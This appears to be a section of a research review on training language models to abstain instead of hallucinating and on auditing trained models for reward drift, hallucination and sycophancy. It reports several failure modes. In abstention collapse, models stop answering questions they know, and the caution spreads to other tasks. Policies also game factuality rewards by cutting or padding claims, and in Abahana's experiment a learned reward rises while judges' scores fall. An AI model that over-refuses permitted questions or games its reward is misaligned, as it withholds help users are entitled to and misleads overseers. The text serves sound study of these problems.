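Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering every question lost points overall. Across 500 easy questions they tracked, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% of these questions right. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented this drop.

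A developer watching only the average reward would miss this failure. At $L = 1$, a model that answers everything and is right 30% of the time averages −0.4, while one that always abstains averages 0, so the average reward rises as the model shifts to always abstaining. Developers should track how often the model answers questions it is known to be able to answer.

In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. Both models' first word determined whether they answered or refused, so models that can refuse in their own words may collapse at a different speed.

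### Adjusting the reward to each question

#### Using the other answers in the group

Gao and colleagues' remedy is an adaptive reward, which depends on whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one response in the group is right, abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining scores +1. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, so that the model learns to recall what it can before it learns to abstain. In the second, all the questions use the adaptive reward.

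Both parts of the method matter. Llama's accuracy was 36.0% with the adaptive reward alone, compared with 42.7% for the full method. When the first stage used only right-or-wrong rewards, the model stopped abstaining entirely and did not resume.

The table compares the full method with a fixed penalty of 1 on Natural Questions.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
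| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fixed | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fixed | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Both models were more accurate after KARL training than before it, and gave far fewer wrong answers. Whether KARL beats the fixed penalty depends on how many points a wrong answer loses. If it loses as many as a correct answer earns, KARL scores higher for Llama (26.0 points per 100 questions against 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). If it loses three times as many, KARL scores lower for both. On Gao and colleagues' own reliability score, KARL does better for both models because that score also penalises frequent abstention.

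The adaptive reward can also penalize abstention when the model is only guessing. It does so when at least one answer in a group is right, and if each guess has a 10% chance of being right, that happens in 57% of groups of eight.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a gentler version that keeps the fixed penalty of 1 but raises or lowers the advantage of abstaining according to the share of attempts that succeed. In the group above, where one attempt in five was right, the advantage of abstaining rises from +0.54 to +1.14. In a single training run, this method beat the fixed penalty on 17 of 31 datasets, about what we would expect if the two methods were equally good.

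#### Estimating difficulty before training

Zhang and colleagues first measure how often an ordinary search agent answers each training question correctly. A right answer then earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns $1 - s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the measured success rate and $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Answering has the higher expected reward when the success rate is above 50% if $\gamma = 1$, or above about 25% if $\gamma = 0.2$. During training, the method also lowers the reward for abstaining if the agent abstains more often than expected, and raises it if the agent abstains too rarely.

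The results below are averages over three sets of questions that require combining several facts. All the agents started from a Qwen2.5-7B model already trained to imitate good searches.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Adjusted, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

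With either abstention reward, about 27–28% of answers were wrong, down from 44%, but the adjusted one kept four more correct answers per 100 questions. It also prevented the collapse in agents trained from scratch, which abstained 24.6% of the time with $\gamma = 0.2$. The adjusted reward requires an extra pass over the training questions to estimate success rates, and developers still have to choose $\gamma$ by experiment.

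### Letting users choose the threshold

A doctor and a quiz player need different thresholds, so it would be useful for one model to follow a target given in the prompt. If the user asks for accuracy of at least $t$, the matching penalty is $t/(1-t)$. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out this goal and says hallucinations should fall steadily as the target rises. One of its methods trained a model on randomly chosen targets, but the model behaved almost the same whatever the target.

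He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, and in those groups the division cancels out the size of the penalty. For example, if seven responses abstain and one answers, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues prove the same for policies that rarely answer. Training then favours any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%.

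He and colleagues solve this by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Very large penalties can then destabilise training, so the researchers gradually shrink all the rewards for demanding targets. This leaves the threshold unchanged, because the rewards for right and wrong answers are scaled equally.

As the target accuracy increased from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target clearly affects the model's behaviour, but users can't take it literally, because a 90% target produced only about 81% accuracy.

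### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Developers or users then decide which answers to accept. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this with

$$\text{reward} = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The squared term is called the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

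If the true chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is

$$q - q(1-c)^2 - (1-q)c^2$$

The slope of the average reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q - c)$, so the best confidence to state is $q$. The average reward is then $q^2$, so the model also earns a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Rewarding calibration alone would remove that second incentive. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would average −0.25. Including $y$ in the reward prevents the deliberately wrong answer from scoring higher.

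Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
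| With confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Stated confidence became very accurate on familiar questions, with almost no downside. But on new kinds of questions it was still off by an average of 21 percentage points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The reward mattered much more than the instructions. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

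Che and colleagues recommend this approach to fix abstention collapse because it requires the model to answer every question during training. They prove that correctness should get more weight than the Brier score, and in their experiments they gave it twice as much. They suggest applying the threshold only when the model is in use. On the mixture that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, this training raised the share of questions that passed the threshold from 47% to about 80%. But the confidence came from a small added network that read the model's internal states, so the result may not hold for confidence stated in words.

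Mohamadi and colleagues' results are less favourable to stated confidence. Whenever errors carried a penalty, their models trained to abstain directly scored better on competition maths than a model that stated its confidence. Their starting model was right almost 90% of the time, so it was at little risk of collapse at moderate penalties. Stated confidence therefore seems most attractive where a model is often wrong. The model still gives the false answer, however, so this approach prevents a hallucination only if something filters out low-confidence answers or the user takes the confidence score into account.

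### Long answers

A biography may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, so it cannot be graded as simply right or wrong against a single reference answer. Training needs a checker that compares the answer with retrieved documents, and this checker usually relies on another language model.

#### Rewarding the share of supported claims

A natural reward is the share of claims that the documents support, but a policy can raise that share without becoming more accurate. If an answer has ten claims and eight are supported, it scores 0.8. Deleting all but one obviously true claim raises the score to 1, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises it to 0.9.

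Both problems occur in practice. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that many earlier studies that optimised this share ended up with shorter, less detailed answers. Adding a reward for detail led to a very detailed and accurate answer that had little to do with the question. This is consistent with the earlier finding that policies rewarded for verified claims add true but irrelevant ones.

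Developers can counter this by adding rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that checks answers against a list of facts prepared before training, adds a reward model's score for general quality, and subtracts a penalty for length. The quality score discourages uninformative answers, but it also brings back a learned model of preferences that the policy can exploit.

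#### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) uses a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives it 1 point if nothing in it contradicts them, or 0 if anything does. Checking the whole answer at once also makes training two to four times faster than checking each claim.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer. This reward alone would allow a model to abstain on every question, but the KL penalty preserves correct answers. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 75% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. With a very small $\beta$, the ideal policy drops the wrong answers and keeps correct answers and abstentions in their original proportions, so it is correct 80% of the time and abstains 20%.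 If the reference model is correct only 0.1% of the time and still abstains 5% of the time, the ideal policy abstains 98% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested this on PopQA, which covers facts of varying obscurity, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The trained Qwen3-8B's behavior roughly matched the theory.

| Measure | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
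|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | about 8% | 55.2% | about 1% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Correct, of all questions | about 20% | about 18% | about 49% | about 44% |

The model gave about 10% fewer correct answers, but far fewer wrong ones. It retained the facts behind the lost answers, since its accuracy didn't fall when the prompt asked for its best guess. It was still wrong on more than half the PopQA questions it answered.

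In biographies, the policy mostly removed false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Averaged over biographies and a second set of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Rewarding the share of supported claims did nearly as well, at 40.6%, but lowered the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval chat test from 54.7% to 42.2%. The all-or-nothing reward left it at 53.9%. Training for general quality as scored by an AI judge raised the share of incorrect claims to 65.4%.

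The all-or-nothing reward still encourages the policy to write less. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, compared with 21% for an answer with thirty. In one experiment with a weaker KL penalty, the policy gave very short, uninformative answers.

A reward that checks only for contradictions also does not penalize invented details that no retrieved document mentions, so it may be weakest on the obscure facts that models are most likely to fabricate. The policy still improved under the evaluation's stricter standard, which counted claims as correct only if documents supported them. But training harder against the same checker could make such inventions more common.

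### New domains and larger models

Learning to abstain on one kind of question often helps with others. Wei and colleagues' Llama model, trained only on factual questions, gave fewer wrong answers to school maths problems (12.7%, down from 16.3%) and slightly more correct ones. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained on one set of medical questions showed a similar trade-off between errors and abstentions on another set.

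Excessive caution can also spread to other tasks. Gao and colleagues trained Llama with the fixed penalty on general-knowledge questions and tested it on biomedical ones. Wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 4.0%, but correct answers also fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. On a set of varied reasoning problems, the model abstained 28.1% of the time and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. KARL transferred better, with 57.7% correct and 9.5% wrong on the biomedical questions, and 62.5% correct on the reasoning problems. Developers who add an abstention reward for factual questions should also test the model on tasks where more caution isn't needed.

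The benefit persists in larger models, though they have fewer errors to remove. With a fixed penalty of 1 and retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues measured these changes on CRAG:

| Model | Wrong before training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Across all four tests, the 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, with almost no change in accuracy. It is the largest model trained in any of these experiments, and leading models may differ from it in how well they recognise what they don't know.

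For long answers, Chen and colleagues trained only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and used a 32-billion-parameter model to check their answers. A developer training a leading model doesn't have a much larger model to check its answers, so the result would depend more on finding documents that confirm or refute each claim.

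## Testing a trained model for reward drift and hallucination

Developers test for reward drift by comparing the learned reward with people's judgement of the policy's latest answers, and for hallucination by checking those answers against the facts. A model can pass either test and fail the other, because raters sometimes approve of false answers and a reward model can overrate a factually correct one.

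### Comparing the learned reward with fresh judgements

The learned reward often keeps rising when training goes wrong, so an audit needs new judgements of the policy's answers. Developers can collect them like this:

1. Set aside a few hundred prompts before training starts.
2. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), generate an answer to every prompt and pair it with the reference model's answer.
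3. Ask raters to choose the better answer in each pair, without telling them which model wrote it.
4. Use the reward model's scores and the Bradley–Terry formula to predict how often raters will choose the policy's answer.
5. Compare the predicted win rate with the actual one.

The difference between the two win rates measures reward drift directly. An invented training run might look like this:

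| KL divergence (nats) | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| 20 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 49 | 90% | 66% | 24 |
| 100 | 96% | 57% | 39 |

The policy performs best at 20 nats, although the gap has already reached 10 points by then. Developers should treat a growing gap as a warning and return to an earlier checkpoint once the actual win rate falls.

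Before training, they should check the reward model's predictions against raters' choices on pairs of the reference model's own answers. If raters choose the favoured answer only 70% of the time when the reward model predicts 80%, the reward model is overconfident even on familiar answers, so some of the gap measured after training isn't due to drift.

Small samples can hide a decline. A win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 comparisons, 5 points with 400 and 2.5 points with 1,600. Detecting the fall from 70% to 66% in the invented run would take about 1,000 comparisons at each checkpoint.

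That is a lot of human work, so it probably makes sense to have people judge a few checkpoints and a held-out scoring model score the rest. The held-out model should have different pretraining and be trained on different comparisons, since a model similar to the reward model may overrate the same answers.

Ordinary raters can reveal drift but not their own mistakes. To catch those mistakes, developers can give the same answers to a second group of raters, along with reliable sources and enough time to read them. If the ordinary raters reject an answer that the reward model scores highly, the reward model has drifted. If they approve the answer but the raters with sources reject it, the ordinary raters made a mistake.

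### What KL divergence can and can't reveal

Tracking KL divergence takes little compute because it requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the policy's answers. Plotting win rates against KL divergence instead of training steps also makes training runs easier to compare, since one run may change the policy much faster than another.

But a low KL divergence doesn't show that a policy is safe. In the earlier examples, raising needless apologies from 0.01% of answers to 69% adds about 5.7 nats of divergence, while raising fabrications from 30% to 96% adds only 1 nat, because the reference model already fabricates often. A KL chart is therefore better at revealing strange new behaviour than at revealing an increase in a common fault.

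### Looking at individual prompts

The average quality score can rise while some answers get much worse. If 52 answers each gain half a point and 12 others each lose a point and a half, the average still rises by about 0.1 points.

Abahana looked for such cases in a small experiment with GPT-2-scale policies and 64 prompts. The experiment compared PPO, DPO and a version of PPO that subtracts a penalty when the reward model is uncertain. A Claude model and a GPT model each rated every answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. For each prompt, Abahana then recorded whether the learned reward and the Claude judge's score each rose or fell from one checkpoint to the next.

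| Training | Both rose | Reward rose, judge fell | Reward fell, judge rose | Both fell | At least one unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no KL penalty | 26 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 136 |
| With a small uncertainty penalty | 27 | 29 | 28 | 21 | 151 |
| With a larger uncertainty penalty | 19 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 154 |
| DPO and supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 512 |

Abahana defines reward hacking as the reward rising while the judge's score falls. In 3 of 12 settings, this pattern did not appear in the averages at any checkpoint but did appear on some individual prompts. In one run with a weak KL penalty, the average reward and the average judge's score both rose between steps 200 and 500, but on 9 of the 64 prompts the reward rose while the judge's score fell.

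One example shows drift and hallucination in the same answer. A user asked about tax software, and an earlier checkpoint named H&R Block and TurboTax. The later checkpoint recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose slightly, from −0.375 to −0.198, while the Claude judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the GPT judge's from 7 to 4.

#### How much of this is noise?

The counts don't show that PPO caused 37 real failures. If the reward and the judge's score moved independently, the four columns in which both changed would be about equal. With plain PPO, each would have about 30 cases, and the actual counts range from 26 to 37. Each judge rated each answer only once, so some of the changes are probably random.

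How often the two scores move in the same direction may be a better statistic. Across all the settings, they moved together in 199 cases and in opposite directions in 249. The learned reward therefore did not help predict whether the judge would prefer the newer answer, which is more worrying than the 14% reward-hacking rate.

The failures also don't seem to cluster on particular prompts. Abahana reports that 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one of the 127 reward-hacking cases, which is about the number expected if the cases were scattered at random. To find out whether a prompt is especially prone to reward hacking, developers can generate several answers to it at each checkpoint and have each answer judged more than once.

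The comparison between methods is weak too. The DPO policies had no reward-hacking cases, but neither score changed in 418 of the 512 cases for DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and a policy that hardly changes can't show much drift. The uncertainty penalty's small benefit may be due to chance, as noted earlier. No humans rated the answers.

#### Disagreement and length

When two judges disagree about whether a policy has improved, someone should read the answers. Average scores can exaggerate the disagreement, though. The average scores from Abahana's two judges moved in opposite directions at 14 of 31 steps between checkpoints, but their scores for a single prompt did so in only 75 of 1,920 comparisons between one checkpoint and the next. Ignoring changes of up to 0.1 points leaves only one of the 14 opposite movements in the averages.

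Agreement between judges is also limited evidence, because models from different developers can make the same mistakes.

Tracking length is useful because reward models often overrate long answers, but it would have missed most of the problem here. Answers in the reward-hacking cases averaged 59 words, compared with 52 for the rest, and both groups had become slightly shorter since the previous checkpoint. Developers should also count lists, apologies, stock phrases and anything else the reward model might favour.

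#### Predicting which answers will get worse

Abahana also trained a simple model to predict reward hacking from measurements taken at the previous checkpoint. Of the 576 test cases, 38 (about 6.6%) were reward hacking. The model flagged about 180 cases, including 30 of those 38. A reviewer who read only the flagged 31% of answers would therefore find 79% of the failures.

This could save some reviewing time, but the prediction may be weaker than it looks. The strongest warning sign was a high score from the judge at the previous checkpoint, and a low learned reward also raised the predicted risk. A high score has more room to fall and a low reward has more room to rise, so random variation alone would give these signs some predictive value. The same prompts also appeared in both the training and test data. Abahana recommends using such predictions to choose what to review, not to certify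 a model.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A hallucination test should report the shares of questions that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals, and ranking models only by error rate would favour one that refuses every question.

Results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, show these differences. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100.

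The test also has a hallucination rate, with a definition that is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model *didn't answer correctly*:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}$$

If $a$ is the share of correct answers and $h$ is the hallucination rate, then

$$\text{wrong answers} = (1-a)\,h \qquad\qquad \text{net score} = 100\,\left[a - (1-a)\,h\right]$$

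If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 50% therefore means that 20% of all its responses are wrong, not half of them.

#### Results in late 2026

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference means that about 12% of its responses were wrong. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate must be roughly 57% (between about 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

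Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Whatever their accuracy, they gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. Carbon can't have answered more than about 66% correctly, because a higher accuracy with so few errors would have put its net score among the top three, which all belong to Claude Fable 5.2 at different settings.

The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with three invented models. The cautious one has the same hallucination rate as the two Gemini models.

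| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Cautious model | 60% | 1.6% | 38.4% | 4% | 58 |
| Weaker model | 40% | 24% | 36% | 40% | 16 |
| Model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than the weaker model but gives half as many wrong answers. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the test, at 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions.

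Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one earns, Claude Fable 5.2 beats the cautious model by 67 points to 58. If it loses three times as many, the cautious model wins by 55 to 43. The two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.8 times what a correct answer earns.

#### Keeping versions apart

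These figures come from version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Most models score lower on this version than on version 1 because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. Comparing a model's version 1 score with its version 1.1 score could therefore make the model seem less reliable when only the questions had changed.

Models have still clearly improved across the two versions. In November 2025, the best model's net score on version 1 was slightly above zero, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. The best model now scores 67 on a harder set of questions. The rise in score therefore probably understates the improvement, though we can't calculate by exactly how much from these two scores.

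Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. A model trained on the public questions would score higher on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, public net scores were on average 0.2 points lower than private ones, so there is little sign that models were trained on the public questions.

#### Calibration is a separate measurement

Kalai and colleagues explain why calibration error, which some tests report as a sign of hallucination, can't replace a count of wrong answers. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible calibration error.

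### Telling the model what an error costs

A fixed test can't show whether a model becomes more cautious when errors matter more. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. The same model can then guess in a quiz and abstain when a mistake would have serious consequences.

In February 2026, they tested this on four leading models using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The prompts included error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, each expressed as an equivalent reward for abstaining. The models answered with and without the double-check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

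The table shows the average score per question, first without the double-check and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
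| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The double-check lowers ordinary accuracy, but it raises every model's score when the prompt states the scoring rule. This was also true for the penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open-rubric tests would encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce hallucination.

However, much of the double-check's benefit seems to come from the penalty itself. With a penalty of 1, the double-check helps every model even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. The result for a stated penalty of zero also comes from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless there, so a model whose answers disagreed chose the better of the two instead. That column shows that a second attempt helps slightly, but it doesn't test abstention.

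Stating the rule also helps because models adjust their answers to it. Without the double-check, a stated penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. In all but one case, models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. This is more encouraging than the result from Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that leading models hardly ever abstained on maths, medical and science questions. The difference may arise because models detect a missing fact, such as an obscure date, more easily than an error in their reasoning.

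The models still didn't abstain enough. Without the double-check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. By the thresholds in the previous section, these scores mean that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

An audit should therefore repeat each question with different stated penalties for wrong answers, and once with no penalty stated. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify how confident they want a model to be. A model that is careful only when the prompt states a penalty could still mislead most of its users.

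### Testing whole conversations

Most hallucination tests use single questions, but people often have long conversations with assistants. If each reply has a 5% chance of containing a fabrication, and the chances are independent, a conversation of ten replies has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. The real risk could be higher, because a model may build on something it invented earlier, or lower, because it may correct itself when the user asks for a source.

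*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a multi-turn audit of chatbots for sycophancy, escalation and the reinforcement of users' delusions. Conversations with almost the same average level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. A multi-turn test for hallucination could usefully record when the first false claim appears, whether later replies rely on it, and whether the model withdraws it when challenged.

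The audit also found that testing a model through its API, the interface for software developers, isn't enough to assess the chatbot that the public uses. A chat product may add its own instructions, memory and search tools, so an auditor should test the product as well as the model. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 showed less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions than ChatGPT-4o, but updated models still showed substantial harmful behaviour.

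One test, repeated on the same API endpoint two months later, gave the opposite result. An audit therefore needs a date, and developers should repeat it after every update. The study didn't measure factual errors, so it supports this way of testing but not any estimate of how often chatbots hallucinate.

### Which weaknesses have faded

Models change so quickly that an old test result may be weak evidence about current ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the results and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

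| Verdict | Share of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 44% | Inventing citations; abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 34% | Hallucinating in niche subjects; inventing software package names; judges preferring longer answers |
| Persists | 16% | – |
| Strengthened | 6% | Praise that follows the user's preference; AI judges preferring their own answers |

Leading models now invent far fewer citations than earlier ones did. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations. Some other models still invent them. Turner (2026) describes the rate for leading models as at or near zero in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study.

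Invented citations still appear in scientific papers, however. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 citations of works that don't exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Many of these papers' authors must have used models older or weaker than the ones that now do well. Testing the newest models measures what the technology can do, but the number of false citations in print also depends on which models people use and whether they check the results.

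The study doesn't show that sycophancy as a whole has grown. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception have expired, but the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers has become stronger. This difference could have arisen if developers trained models to resist pressure on factual questions, where a wrong answer is easy to identify, while raters and users continued to reward agreeable opinions. Queen and Zou did not test this explanation.

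AI judges increasingly prefer their own answers, so an audit that uses a judge based on the same model as the policy may make both look better than they are. Developers should use at least one judge from a different model family, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

### What leaderboards can't show

A leaderboard can show that one model makes fewer errors than another, but rarely why. Between two releases, a developer may change the model's size, its pretraining data, the human comparisons, the reward for declining to answer and the search tools. Developers seldom disclose which of these changes affected a score.

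*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which tested 44 models, acknowledges this limit. Its comparisons between generations are only observational, because newer models also differ in size, price tier and training. AA-Omniscience has the same limit. Claude Fable 5.2's net score is strong evidence that the model knows a lot and guesses wrongly on fairly few questions, but weak evidence for any particular training method, because Artificial Analysis' results don't show how Anthropic achieved the score.

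Fixed public questions can also end up in training data, and changing a single word can shift a result, as *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* points out. The paper recommends adding fresh test material to the fixed set. Asking each question in several wordings would also help.

To find out whether a method works, researchers have to hold everything else constant. They can start from the same model, use the same prompts and amount of training, change only the loss or the reward, and repeat the run with several random seeds. Failing that, developers can release a copy of the model after each stage of training, as Tülu 3's did.

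Researchers should save every answer along with the summary scores, because the models may soon be unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that queried fifteen models in May and June 2026, ten of which were no longer available by mid-August. The researchers could still recheck much of their analysis because they had kept 293 raw outputs. Auditors can also apply a stricter definition of hallucination or a better judge to saved answers after a model has been withdrawn.
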